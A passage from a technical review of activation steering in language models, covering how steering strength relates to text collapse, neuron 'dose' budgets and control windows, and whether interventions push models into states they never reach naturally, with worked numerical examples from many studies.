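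Small coefficients promote the concept with relatively little damage to the model's predictions, because the concept's log-odds grow in proportion to α while the damage grows with α². At α = 0.1, the combined probability of "glad" and "joyful" rises from 0.300 to 0.341, and perplexity rises by about 0.5%. At α = 1, the probability reaches 0.741, but perplexity rises by 73%.

### The extreme limit in a real transformer

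A real transformer has normalization and, usually, more layers after the steered one. Suppose a researcher adds α·v to the stream h after some layer. The final logits are then

logits = W · norm(h + α·v + R(α))

where R(α) is the sum of everything that the later layers add. Because each of these layers normalizes its input, its output stays within fixed limits however long the residual stream becomes. The term α·v has no such limit. At a large enough coefficient it outweighs both h and R(α), so the stream points almost exactly along v.

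Suppose the stream has only two numbers, two prompts produce h = (4, 7) and h = (−6, 2), and v = (0, 3). The table shows the normalized streams, ignoring the contribution of later layers.

| Coefficient α | Stream from (4, 7) | Stream from (−6, 2) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.50, 0.87) | (−0.95, 0.32) |
| 1 | (0.37, 0.93) | (−0.77, 0.64) |
| 10 | (0.11, 0.99) | (−0.18, 0.98) |
| 100 | (0.01, 1.00) | (−0.02, 1.00) |

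The two prompts start with very different streams and end with practically the same one. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that the logits approach W·norm(v) as α grows and W·norm(−v) as it becomes very negative. Neither limit depends on the prompt. If the intervention also acts on the generated text, every new word comes from the same distribution, whatever the model has already written. Always picking the most probable word would then repeat one word forever.

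The fixed distribution also explains why the damage levels off. In the simplified model, cross-entropy keeps rising with α because the probability of every word except the favoured ones goes to zero. In a real transformer, the logits settle at finite values, so every word keeps a nonzero probability and cross-entropy approaches a constant.

Several words can share the probability in this limit, and how widely it spreads depends on the vector. *Learning to Steer, Steering to See* (2026) calculates this limiting distribution for another purpose. The study trained steering vectors to reproduce the gains from reinforcement learning, then passed each vector directly through the normalization and the output matrix. Vectors from lower and middle layers gave diffuse distributions, while those from late layers concentrated the probability on particular words. At an extreme coefficient, a vector with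 a diffuse distribution would therefore make the model produce a jumble of many words instead of endlessly repeating a few.

Scaling a neuron by s adds (s − 1)·a·v, so as s grows, the output on each token approaches one fixed distribution if the activation a is positive and another if it is negative. Scaling cannot reach either limit in Gemma 2 and Gemma 3, because they apply an extra normalization after each feed-forward block.

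### Tests on eleven models

Taimeskhanov and colleagues tested models ranging from a one-layer network with 9 million parameters to Qwen3-8B, including versions of GPT-2, Gemma 3, Llama 2 and Mistral. They steered towards 12 concepts, such as joy, evil, lying and mathematics. For each concept, Gemma 3 12B wrote 500 texts that expressed it. Another 500 texts, used for contrast, either expressed the opposite or came from the tested model, given an empty prompt. The researchers added the resulting steering vector at every position of the prompt.

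They then plotted the probabilities of the eight words that were most likely at α = 200. Most of these words peaked at a lower coefficient and then declined, while a few rose all the way, as the theory predicts. The declines are the informative result, because choosing words by their final probability guarantees that they end up high. The pattern also appeared when they built the vector from only 10 texts on each side, and when they steered only the last token.

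The words that dominated at α = 200 were mostly related to the concept. The researchers list examples from the ten most probable next words across their models.

| Concept | Examples at α = 200 |
|---|---|
| Joy | happiness, ecstatic, joyful, laughter |
| Evil | destruction, terror, murderous, deadly |
| Mathematics | algebra, infinite, geometric, Pythagorean |
| Coding | robot, automated, widget, software |
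| Lying | absurd, ridiculous, thieves, truth |
| Apathy | okay, yeah, whatnot, probably |

The list is a selection that omits word fragments. When the researchers steered early layers, the dominant words were less often related to the concept. At α = −200, none of the plotted words were related to it. In models that normalize by length alone, the logits as α goes to −∞ are exactly the negatives of those as α goes to +∞, so the top words are those that adding v suppresses most. These words need not express an opposite idea.

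The simplified theory predicts that the words with the highest M will dominate. This was true at the final layer but generally not in the middle layers. The difference makes sense because only normalization and the output matrix come after the final layer, which is close to the simplified model. A vector added in the middle also passes through many layers that change its effect on the output.

The researchers measured a concept's probability by generating 32 replies to each of 12 prompts at every strength and using Gemma 3 12B to judge whether each reply expressed the concept. The probability mostly followed an S-curve as strength increased, but the curves were less regular for early layers, for Llama 2 and for harder concepts such as lying. A reply counted if it contained any word linked to the concept, even in a nonsensical sentence, so a high score does not mean that the text was still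 readable.

For some layers and concepts, the most probable next token over a range of coefficients was a hyphen or a full stop, and the output degenerated. This cannot happen in the simplified setting, where every word outside the concept has an M of zero or less, but a real vector can also favour a full stop. Suppose a full stop has a probability of 10% and an M of 1, "joy" has 0.1% and an M of 2, and all other words have an M of 0. At α = 3, the full stop has a probability of 61% and "joy" 12%. At α = 6, "joy" has 80% and the full stop 20%. A common token with a moderate M can therefore become the most probable at medium coefficients before the intended word overtakes it.

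Other irregularities came from the judge. When the researchers steered Gemma 3 1B towards evil, the measured probability rose, dipped and rose again. The early rise came from replies with words such as "cold" and "sad", which the judge wrongly counted as evil. A stricter judge prompt, with examples of what not to count, removed much of this early rise.

In every model, cross-entropy on a million tokens of web text formed a U-shape around α = 0 and levelled off at large coefficients of either sign. Steering towards evil also lowered accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

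Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, found similar curves in Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-7B with a different measure. They wrote pairs of answers to the same question, one showing a concept and the other its opposite, and compared the model's probabilities for the two. If the simplified formula held at every strength, the logarithm of the ratio of these probabilities would change linearly with the coefficient, because the sum in the denominator cancels out. The logarithm was linear for small coefficients, then flattened. The total probability of the two answers peaked near a coefficient of zero, fell on both sides and levelled off. Xu and colleagues attribute the decline to internal states moving away from those the model learned to handle. Normalization alone would also flatten both curves once the output distribution stopped changing.

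### Which results survive without the assumptions

The assumptions are unrealistic because real contexts mix concepts, abstract ideas such as deception don't correspond to fixed lists of words, and no large model predicts its training data perfectly. Some results depend on these assumptions more than others.

| Result | What it needs | What can happen otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Steered probability is proportional to p(z)·exp(α·M(z)) | Logits that change in proportion to α | It holds only approximately, for small α, and M varies with the prompt |
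| Most words rise and then fall | The same condition | A word can have more than one peak |
| The concept follows a rising S-curve | Also, higher M for the concept's words than for others | Other tokens, such as punctuation, can take over |
| Cross-entropy rises as α² near zero | Proportional logits and perfect training | The lowest point can lie slightly away from zero |
| The output stops depending on the prompt, and cross-entropy levels off | Normalization before each later block and before the output, and a nonzero v | The output need not approach a fixed distribution |

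The assumption of perfect training matters most for the claim that steering always worsens the model's average predictions. If a real model gives joyful words slightly too little probability, a small push towards joy can improve those predictions. The tests suggest that any such gain is small, because the measured curves were lowest around a coefficient of zero.

The S-curve still holds if the strict two-probability rule is relaxed so that a word's probability varies across contexts from its own concept, as long as its lower probability after all other contexts stays the same. The curve depends on M being positive for the concept's words and zero or negative for the rest, which Taimeskhanov and colleagues say seems to hold in practice.

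The prompt-independent limit holds without the assumptions about concepts or training, but it describes only very large coefficients. How large they must be depends on the lengths of v and of the residual stream. The researchers used α = 200 for ordinary difference vectors but 2,000 for vectors they had first scaled to length 1. In the layers steered in *FearCaut-Qwen*, a coefficient of 200 would have added a vector tens of times as long as the residual stream. Text usually becomes unusable well before the added vector reaches that length.

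## At what strength does the output collapse, and can that be predicted?

Text stops being fluent at a much smaller coefficient than the one that makes the output independent of the prompt. In seven of the eight open models that Liu tested in June 2026, text broke down once a neuron added a vector about 1.4 to 1.8 times as long as the residual stream. In Gemma-3-4B, a small Google model, a vector less than a third as long as the stream was enough. These multiples roughly predict the strength at which a model's text will collapse. The strength at which a neuron begins to change a behaviour is harder to predict, and researchers still have to measure it.

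### Measuring the dose

Liu borrows the word "dose" from pharmacology for the amount t of a neuron's write direction v that an intervention adds to the residual stream r:

r(t) = r + t·v

Scaling a neuron with activation a by a factor s gives a dose of (s − 1)·a, and holding the activation at c gives a dose of c − a. To compare doses between neurons and layers, Liu divides the length of the stream by the length of v to get a budget B, and expresses the dose as a multiple of it, the relative dose g:

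B = ‖r‖ / ‖v‖  
g = t / B

At a dose of B, the added vector is exactly as long as the residual stream.

The next layer normalizes the stream, so mainly its direction matters. The alignment, cos θ, is the cosine of the angle between r(t) and v. It is 0 when the two are at right angles and 1 when they point the same way. Most write directions are almost at right angles to the residual stream, so r and t·v form the two short sides of a right triangle, and

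cos θ = g / √(1 + g²)

Suppose the residual stream has length 100 and v has length 2, so B is 50. The last column shows how much of the original stream remains after normalization, 1/√(1 + g²).

| Dose t | Length of the added vector | Relative dose g | Alignment cos θ | Original stream remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 15 | 30 | 0.3 | 0.29 | 0.96 |
| 50 | 100 | 1 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
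| 75 | 150 | 1.5 | 0.83 | 0.55 |
| 150 | 300 | 3 | 0.95 | 0.32 |

If the neuron's activation is 2, a dose of 15 requires a scaling factor of 8.5 and a dose of 75 requires a factor of 38.5. On a token where the activation is only 0.5, the factor of 8.5 gives a dose of 3.75. The same factor can therefore be harmless on one token and strong on the next.

Liu added write directions to six models at several doses, and the measured alignments matched the formula to within 0.02. The match mainly confirms that write directions are nearly at right angles to the stream. A few neurons were exceptions, with alignments of 0.24 and 0.36 before any intervention.

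The geometry also works in reverse. A formula in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (2026) gives the length of the vector needed to bring a token to a chosen alignment γ:

added length = ‖r‖ · (γ·√(1 − c²) / √(1 − γ²) − c)

Here c is the token's alignment before the intervention. In a stream of length 100, reaching a target alignment of 0.3 takes an added vector of length 31 if c = 0 but only 11 if c = 0.2. A fixed dose therefore produces different alignments on different tokens. Liu's budget uses one value of ‖r‖ for each layer, measured on generic text, so it doesn't account for this variation.

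### The trigger and the ceiling

Liu marks two points on the alignment scale. The trigger is the alignment at which the behaviour changes, and the ceiling is the alignment at which the text collapses. A neuron can control a behaviour only if its trigger lies below its ceiling. The range between them is the control window.

The clearest example is a neuron in Meta's open model Llama-3.1-8B. On prompts such as "3 + 4 =", the model adds correctly at low doses. From an alignment of about 0.3, it multiplies instead and writes "3 × 4 = 12". The output begins to break down at around 0.75. The change in behaviour is easy to score because arithmetic can be checked exactly, without a judge.

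| Behaviour | Model | Trigger | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplies instead of adding | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.3 to 0.4 | 0.84 |
| Multiplies instead of adding | Qwen3.5-2B | 0.31 | 0.84 |
| Answers English questions in Chinese | Qwen3-4B | 0.32 | 0.84 |
| Declares simple sums "mathematically impossible" | Qwen3.5-2B | about 0.6 | Not reached in the tested range |

As a control, Liu dosed ten random neurons with similar budgets in the Llama arithmetic neuron's layer and ten more in the language neuron's layer. None of them produced the switch, and the model kept writing correct sums and fluent English. Dosing the language neuron produced the switch even when the prompt told the model to answer only in English.

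The measured trigger also depends on how much of the reply the researcher reads. The arithmetic neuron never changed the answer within the first six tokens, and the product first appeared by the eighth, whatever the dose. The language neuron usually switched the reply to Chinese from the first token, as it did at an alignment of 0.28. Near the bottom of its window the switch came later, taking 96 tokens at 0.20. A researcher who read only the first few words would therefore overestimate the trigger.

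Many behaviours may have no such neuron. Liu tested 1,200 neurons in Llama-3.1-8B for one that would make the model answer in JSON and found none. A faster search over 57,344 neurons found many that encouraged an opening brace, but none that produced valid JSON on most prompts. A search for a neuron that would reverse the order of a sorted list also failed. Its few apparent successes came from lists that already began with their largest number.

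The language switch does not work in most models either. Liu, Li and Wu (2026), in *Perturbation Probing*, computed a direction from the stored vectors of common English and Chinese tokens and added it to the residual stream to try to switch replies from English to Chinese. This worked on 99.1% of 580 prompts in three models and failed in the other 16. All three had been trained in both languages, and their last feed-forward block contributed 0.3 to 1.1 times as much to the choice of language as the stream entering it. Liu's budget applies this kind of ratio to a single neuron.

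### Where the text collapsed

To find the ceilings, Liu raised the dose on 24 randomly chosen neurons in each of the first six models until the text became too repetitive, meaning that its distinct-bigram ratio fell below 0.30. This ratio is the number of different pairs of neighbouring words divided by the total number of pairs. "The sea the sea the sea the sea" has seven pairs but only two different ones, so it scores 0.29, just under the limit. Chinese has no spaces between words, so for Chinese replies Liu counted different characters instead.

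The collapse coefficient m is the dose at collapse divided by B, and the ceiling is m/√(1 + m²). The last column of the table shows how much of the variation in collapse dose within a model the budget accounts for, with 1 meaning all of it.

| Model | Collapse coefficient m | Ceiling | Participation ratio | Variation explained by B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 1.37 | 0.81 | 9.1 | 0.76 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 1.38 | 0.81 | 5.4 | 0.25 |
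| Qwen3.5-2B | 1.43 | 0.82 | 27.5 | 0.48 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.46 | 0.83 | 25.3 | 0.40 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 1.62 | 0.85 | 7.7 | 0.50 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 1.65 | 0.86 | 18.7 | 0.71 |
| Mistral-7B | 1.79 | 0.87 | 184 | 0.74 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.31 | 0.30 | 1.1 | 0.97 |

Within a model, the residual stream's length varies about tenfold from layer to layer, but the collapse coefficient changes only modestly, so a dose expressed as a multiple of B transfers between layers far better than a raw dose. It is still imprecise for a single neuron. In Llama-3.1-8B, the standard deviation of the coefficient was 29% of its average, which corresponds to a range of about 1.0 to 1.9 times B. When the models are pooled, the budget explains 98% of the variation, but Liu discards this figure because Gemma's much larger budgets account for most of the fit.

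Liu explains Gemma's fragility by how concentrated its residual stream is. The participation ratio estimates how many entries carry the stream's length. The usual formula is

participation ratio = (sum of squared entries)² / (sum of fourth powers of the entries)

Four equal entries give 4, and a vector dominated by one entry gives a value near 1. Gemma-3-4B has a median of 1.1, so one entry accounts for almost all of the length. Suppose that entry is 100 and the other entries together have a length of 20. The whole stream has a length of about 102, so adding a vector of length 30 is a relative dose of only 0.3. But the added vector is 1.5 times as long as the other entries together, which carry nearly all the information, and the other models collapse at about that multiple.

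This explanation depends heavily on one model. Across all eight models, the collapse coefficient tends to rise with the participation ratio, but the correlation of 0.67 is not statistically significant. Phi-3.5-mini has a fairly concentrated stream, yet it collapses at about the same coefficient as Qwen3-4B. Mistral-7B's ratio is seven times Llama's, but its coefficient is only a fifth higher. The participation ratio may help identify an extreme case like Gemma, but it is little help in ranking the rest.

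The budget also doesn't explain why the collapse is so sudden. The text fails over a narrow range of doses, even though the alignment rises smoothly with the dose and more than half of the original stream remains after normalization at 1.5 times B. Feedback may contribute, because the model's output becomes part of its input, and a few repeated words make further repetition more likely.

### How a window closes

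In the simplest case, the ceiling is below the trigger, so the text collapses before the behaviour changes. Gemma-3-4B's ceiling is 0.30, which is about where the easiest switches begin in other models and well below the trigger of 0.6 for the "mathematically impossible" replies.

A neuron may also be unable to push the residual stream far enough, as happens in Gemma 3 because of its extra normalization after each feed-forward block. Liu held each of four Gemma neurons at values up to 80 in either direction, and the alignment never exceeded 0.19. The text remained fluent, but the neurons could not reach a trigger. Adding the same write directions straight to the residual stream raised the alignment to about 0.9, though the text collapsed well before that point. In Llama and Qwen models, which lack the extra normalization, the two methods gave the same alignments. Changing a single neuron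 can still be useful in some Gemma models. Lazaridis and colleagues stopped repetition loops in Gemma 4 E2B this way, perhaps because breaking a loop takes a smaller push.

Later layers tend to tolerate larger doses because the residual stream vector gets longer with depth, but a neuron can be too close to the output to change the behaviour. In two Qwen models, neurons about nine tenths of the way through the layers had no effect on the behaviour at any dose that left the text fluent. Liu attributes this to the small number of layers left to turn the added vector into a different decision.

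### What the account predicts

Liu concedes that the control-window law is "close to a definition". Coherent control means that a behaviour changes while the text is still fluent, so by definition the trigger lies below the ceiling, and no experiment could contradict that. The account can be tested only if it predicts the trigger and the ceiling before anyone intervenes on the neuron.

Liu wrote down predictions for 15 neurons in five models before intervening on them. All 15 were linked to refusal, which switches more gradually and reaches half its effect at an alignment of about 0.45. Replies that no longer refused often had no useful content.

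The average error was 0.14 for the 14 neurons with a predicted ceiling, and about 0.07 for neurons in the first 80% of the layers. Because the alignment scale is compressed near 1, a small error in the ceiling can mean a large error in the dose. In the example with a budget of 50, a predicted ceiling of 0.82 corresponds to a dose of 72. An error of 0.14 in either direction gives ceilings from 0.68 to 0.96, which correspond to doses from 46 to 171.

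A much cruder rule would have done just as well. Assigning a ceiling of 0.83 to every Llama and Qwen neuron and 0.30 to every Gemma neuron gives an average error of 0.14 on the same 14 neurons. Liu's adjustments for each model and for depth therefore gained nothing on this sample. The accuracy came from the budget, which converts doses into alignments, and from one measured coefficient for each family of models. A researcher would have to measure that coefficient for a new family before predicting its ceilings.

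Liu also predicted whether each of the 15 windows would be open or closed and got 11 right. Ten were open, so predicting "open" every time would have scored 10. Liu therefore treats the error in the ceiling, not the number of correct predictions, as the main result.

In one case, Liu predicted that a neuron could only do damage, because holding it at a large fixed value had produced only broken text. But smaller doses in the opposite direction changed the behaviour while the text stayed fluent. In another case, the first measurements put the trigger at 0.67 and the ceiling at 0.57, which would have contradicted the law. Liu then tested the two directions separately. Adding the write direction made the text collapse, while subtracting it changed the behaviour at an alignment of about 0.40 and left the text fluent up to at least 0.85. The trigger and the ceiling therefore have to be measured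 in the same direction.

The two neurons near the output are harder to reconcile with the account. Liu had specified in advance that a collapse far below the predicted ceiling would count against the law. One of these neurons collapsed at 0.27 against a prediction of 0.74, and the other at 0.46 against 0.78. Liu counts both as closed windows, because neither showed any change in behaviour, and concludes that no neuron contradicted the law, but the predicted ceilings were much too high for both.

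The account is weakest at predicting the trigger. Liu predicted 0.45 for almost all the neurons, based on the type of behaviour, but the measured triggers ranged from 0.22 to 0.70. Two attempts to improve the predictions failed. One looked for early signs of control at doses too small to change the behaviour, but neurons that could control it averaged 0.16 on this measure, compared with 0.13 for random neurons from the same layers. The other used the curvature of the model's preference as the dose increased, and for several neurons it predicted a trigger above 1, which is impossible for a cosine. Although correcting for direction removed much of that error, the formula still failed for the arithmetic neuron, whose effect develops over several tokens.

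### Why gradients favour neurons that break the text

When researchers rank candidate neurons by gradient, a neuron with a longer write direction tends to score higher, because each unit of dose moves the stream further. It also has a smaller budget. At a dose of zero, the alignment rises at a rate of

1/B = ‖v‖ / ‖r‖

Two neurons in the same layer have the same ‖r‖. If it is 100 and their write directions have lengths of 2 and 4, their budgets B are 50 and 25. A dose of 40 gives the first neuron an alignment of 0.62, where the text is probably still fluent, and the second an alignment of 0.85, where it has probably collapsed. The second neuron is also likely to rank higher by gradient, so if a researcher gives every neuron the same dose, many of the top candidates will only break the text. Setting the dose as a multiple of B avoids this problem.

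The gradient misses neurons that have almost no effect until the change is large or the model has written several tokens. When Liu ranked a pool of 61 neurons by gradient, the arithmetic neuron came last. The language neuron was in the bottom few percent of its ranking, although it changed the output language on all 12 test prompts. Ranking by curvature instead put the arithmetic neuron first in the pool, but in a search of 200 neurons in two Qwen models, the neurons with the highest curvature had no effect.

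Liu's title, *Leverage Is Not Reach*, refers to this gap between how strongly a neuron moves the model's state and what it can control. The evidence covers only next-token gradients, and Liu makes no claim about methods that sum gradients over a longer reply. Gradients can also find good controllers, as they did with Park and colleagues' investment neuron. *Perturbation Probing* avoids gradients by changing the prompt slightly and ranking neurons by how much their activations respond, weighted by how directly they write to the target score. In Qwen3-4B, Liu and colleagues lowered that score by 56% with ten neurons chosen this way and by 41% with the best gradient method. In Llama, the gradient methods did better.

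### Why a coefficient does not transfer between models

Experiments with steering vectors have found equally large differences between models. In *Defense-in-Depth for LLMs*, Sharma, Dlugosz and colleagues (2026) steered four open models towards and away from sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user against the evidence. They scaled every steering vector to length 1, added it after three neighbouring layers, and tried the same ten coefficients between −6 and 30 on each model. They called a setting usable if at most 20% of the answers were empty or repetitive, and a crash if at least 80% were.

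| Model | Usable coefficients | Crash |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | −2.5 to 2.5 | −6, and 6 or more |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −2.5 to 2.5 | 20 or more |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | −6 to 30 | None |
| Phi-3.5 Mini | −6 to 30, but most answers were cut off from 6 upwards | None |

Mistral had the highest collapse coefficient in Liu's test but has the lowest here. The norm of the residual stream probably explains most of the difference. In *Steering Under Compression*, Bhandari and Wade (2026) measured that norm in the middle layers of four models. They also steered the models toward longer or shorter reasoning, again with unit vectors, and recorded the range of coefficients at which almost no replies failed. A reply failed if it never ended, got stuck repeating itself or was empty.

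| Model | Length of the residual stream | Coefficients with almost no failures | Same range divided by the length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.4 | −6 to 8 | −0.64 to 0.85 |
| Mistral-7B | 10.4 | −4 to 4 | −0.38 to 0.38 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 267 | −40 to 40 | −0.15 to 0.15 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 403 | −200 to 200 | −0.50 to 0.50 |

By these lengths, a coefficient of 20 adds a vector twice as long as the residual stream in Llama and less than a tenth as long in Qwen. Dividing the coefficient by the length of the residual stream reduces the difference between models from 50-fold to about sixfold. It also changes the models' order, with Qwen tolerating the smallest push relative to its residual stream, although Liu's Qwen models withstood neuron doses of about 1.4 to 1.7 times B. One likely reason is that a vector for reply length acts directly on the decision to stop writing, so it can cause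 a failure while the stream still points mostly in its original direction.

Steering towards shorter reasoning also failed abruptly. It cut the reasoning's length by 12% to 30%, depending on the model, but the next increase in strength produced empty replies. Bhandari and Wade found nearly the same limits when they stored the models' weights with fewer bits.

The layer also matters. When Sharma and colleagues applied a coefficient of 28 to Qwen at different depths, all answers were degenerate at layer 16, 58% at layer 18, and none at layer 20. This could be because the residual stream has a larger norm in later layers, or because fewer layers remain to amplify the disturbance.

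Another possible unit for steering strength is the steering vector's length before scaling, which is the distance between the two average activations that define it. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Your LLM, Your Style*, steered seven Llama, Qwen and Gemma 2 models between opposite styles of behaviour, such as tidy and improvised. For each model they chose the layer and the pair of coefficients that changed its choices most while keeping unreadable and repetitive answers rare. The chosen coefficients varied about 50-fold between models, but as multiples of the vector's original length they all fell between 1.4 and 2.8 in the negative direction and between 2.1 and 4.1 in the positive one. The agreement may be looser than this, because both coefficients chosen for Qwen2.5-32B were at the ends of the range tested, so larger ones might also have worked.

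The same team tested how much a vector's direction matters when its length is fixed. In Llama-3.1-8B, the largest vectors they added were less than 30% as long as the residual stream. Steering vectors of this size moved the model's choices by 78 percentage points on average between the negative and positive settings. Random vectors of the same length, added at the same layer, moved them by 9 points, and the replies stayed fluent with their original reasoning intact. A vector's length relative to the residual stream therefore helps estimate when text will break, but its effect before then also depends on its direction.

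## Do interventions push the model into states it never reaches by itself, and does that matter?

Almost every intervention puts the model into an internal state that no ordinary text produces. Often this does no harm, because the difference does not affect the later layers. But it can make a neuron look responsible for a behaviour that it does not normally cause, and the evidence for this is fairly clear, at least in small constructed networks. It may also be why strong interventions ruin the model's text, but the evidence for this is mixed, because two changes of the same size can damage text in very different ways.

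### How an intervention leaves the natural range

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, call a state divergent if it lies outside the set of states that the model produces on natural inputs. They proved that swapping a single number between two natural states can be enough. Suppose the states for one class of input fill a disc of radius r around a centre c. One state lies at c + (r, 0) and another at c + (0, r), both on the edge. Keeping the first coordinate of one and the second coordinate of the other gives c + (r, r), whose distance from the centre is

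√(r² + r²) = √2 · r ≈ 1.41 r

Replacing a neuron's activation with its value on another real input doesn't guarantee a natural state, because each value can be ordinary even if the combination never occurs. Suppose the natural activations of two neurons fill a disc of radius 1. Many swaps stay inside the disc, but a researcher who tries enough pairs of inputs will eventually get a state outside it, at worst √2 from the center. Among convex shapes (those without dents or holes), only a box with sides parallel to the axes contains the result of every swap. Real activations would fill such a box only if each neuron could take any of its values alongside any values of the others.

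Grant and colleagues also measured the divergence that three common methods cause in models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Mean-difference patching adds the difference between two average states, as a steering vector does. A sparse autoencoder replaces the state with an approximate reconstruction. Distributed alignment search learns a rotation of the state that puts one variable, such as whether a noun is plural, into a few coordinates, and then swaps those coordinates between inputs.

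They used earth mover's distance, the average distance that the points in one cloud must move to turn it into another. For all three methods, the altered states were further from the natural ones than natural states were from each other. The methods still usually produce the intended behaviour, and the researchers stress that divergence alone does not make a method invalid.

*Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) proves a more general result for steering vectors. With probability 1, no prompt produces exactly the state of a steered model. There are only countably many prompts, so their states make up only countably many points in a space with thousands of continuous dimensions. A steered state can match one of them only if the steering vector exactly equals the difference between two of these points. If the model's initial weights are random, the chance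 of this is zero, and ordinary training keeps it at zero. Even a vector built to force a match at one token would fail to match at the next.

This theorem is little help in judging whether divergence matters, because it concerns whether states are exactly equal, not how far apart they are. It holds for a coefficient of a billionth as well as for one of a thousand. The practical lesson for safety tests is that steering a model into harmful behaviour does not show that a user could get the same behaviour with a prompt.

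Some effective steering vectors are much longer than the natural changes in a model's state. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (Shih, Winnicki and Darve, 2026) compared steering vectors with the change in the model's state between a source task and a target task. In two selected cases, one in Qwen and one in Llama, the vectors were 77 and 26 times as long as the median natural change. They produced 54% and 82% of the reference effect, while vectors of natural length did little. Copying in the natural target state at the steered layer alone gave less than 2% of the gain from copying it at all the remaining layers. In these cases, steering changed the answer without recreating the state that normally leads to it.

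### When the later layers ignore the change

Grant and colleagues call divergence harmless to a researcher's claim when it makes no difference to the computation that the claim is about. In the simplest case, the next step multiplies the state h by a matrix W, and the intervention adds a vector v for which W·v = 0. Then

W·(h + v) = W·h + W·v = W·h

and the rest of the model receives exactly what it would have received anyway.

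The same idea applies when later layers use only part of the information in a coordinate. Suppose they respond only to whether the coordinate is positive. Its value is normally about 2 on short sentences and about 5 on long ones, while another coordinate tracks sentence length. Swapping in the value from a short sentence can give a long sentence a value of 2, a combination the model never produces by itself. The output stays the same because 2 and 5 are both positive.

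Trained models generally seem to tolerate small deviations in their internal states. *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (2024) describes large regions of the residual stream after the first layer within which small changes barely alter the output. It also reports that the straight path between two prompts' states usually crosses only one boundary between regions, although hundreds or thousands of gates inside the network switch sign along that path. The boundaries sharpen with training and model size. Sharp boundaries could help explain why behaviour sometimes switches suddenly as an intervention's coefficient rises, but the experiments covered states between two natural ones, not large steering vectors.

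Whether a change is harmless depends on what the researcher is claiming. A change that doesn't affect the model's answer may still alter the activations in the next few layers, so it could mislead anyone studying those layers.

### How a neuron can seem to cause what it does not

Grant and colleagues call divergence pernicious when it activates a hidden pathway, meaning a unit, direction or circuit that is silent on natural inputs but influences the output once an intervention wakes it. An intervention can also mislead by upsetting a balance that always holds in normal running. One of their invented networks makes a yes-or-no decision from the sign of

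y = h₁ − h₂ + ½h₃ + ½h₄

On every natural input h₁ equals h₂, so the two cancel, and only h₃ and h₄ affect the decision. One input gives the state (1, 1, 1, 1) and y = 1. Another gives (3, 3, −1, −1) and y = −1. Copying h₂ from the second input into the first gives (1, 3, 1, 1) and y = −1, the second input's answer. This makes h₂ appear to carry the decision, although it has no effect on the decision on natural inputs. Grant and colleagues think such exact cancellation is unlikely in practical models.

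Their main example uses a steering vector. A state of four numbers feeds three units, and the network chooses class A if the sum of their outputs is positive:

unit 1 = max(0, 0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂ + 0.5h₄ − 0.5)  
unit 2 = max(0, h₂ − 0.5)  
unit 3 = max(0, h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄)

Classes A and B each have two natural states. Subtracting the average B state from the average A state gives the steering vector (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5).

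| State | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| A: (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B: (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B: (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 0, 1, 0) steered: (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| (0, 0, 1, 1) steered: (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

Steering turns both B states into A, but for the state (0, 0, 1, 0) the whole effect comes from unit 3, which is inactive on all four natural states. A researcher who recorded activations during steering could wrongly conclude that unit 3 detects class A when the model runs normally.

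Grant and colleagues suggest moving the steered state to the nearest weighted average of natural A states and checking whether the effect survives. Here the nearest such average is (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), where the sum is 0, so the effect disappears. They take this as confirmation that divergence produced the effect. But the check is not that specific, because it also removes the successful effect on the other B state, which used only unit 1. The point (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0) is the plain average of the two natural A states, and the network does not classify it as A.

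A hidden pathway can also go unnoticed until the context changes. In an extended version of the network, a context value can push the answer to a third class, C. This happens above 0.75 when unit 3 is active, but only above 1.25 on natural states. Tests that use only context values below 0.75 would miss the difference.

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) describes how the same kind of illusion can arise in real feed-forward blocks. Some combinations of neurons write nothing to the residual stream because their write directions cancel. Others could change the output but lie dormant because they hardly vary between inputs. Suppose the first coordinate of a state is disconnected and the second is dormant, and two inputs give the states (1, 0) and (−1, 0). Copying the whole second state into the first run changes nothing downstream. Copying only the part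 along (1, 1) gives (0, −1), which activates the dormant coordinate.

In their test on sentences with two names, patching one such direction in a feed-forward block lowered the preference for the right name by 46.7%. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) contrasts this with patching the entire block, which slightly raised the preference (−8% on the same measure). A part having more effect than the whole is a warning sign but not proof of a problem, because a direction that the 2023 paper's checks had validated also had a larger effect than the whole state.

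### How often does it happen in real models?

Nobody knows in advance which interventions on a real model succeed for the right reason, so Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted hidden pathways in four models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. They set each pathway's threshold just above the highest value reached on any test prompt, so no test prompt activated it by itself. They then ran about 1.4 million interventions on two tasks, choosing between "is" and "are" and choosing between "he" and "she". They counted a successful intervention as having the wrong mechanism if switching off the planted pathways flipped the answer.

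Distance from natural states predicted these cases poorly. On the pronoun task, two measures of distance had an AUROC of 0.21 to 0.46, which is worse than guessing, and neither exceeded 0.62 on any task. If anything, the misleading successes were closer to natural states than the genuine ones.

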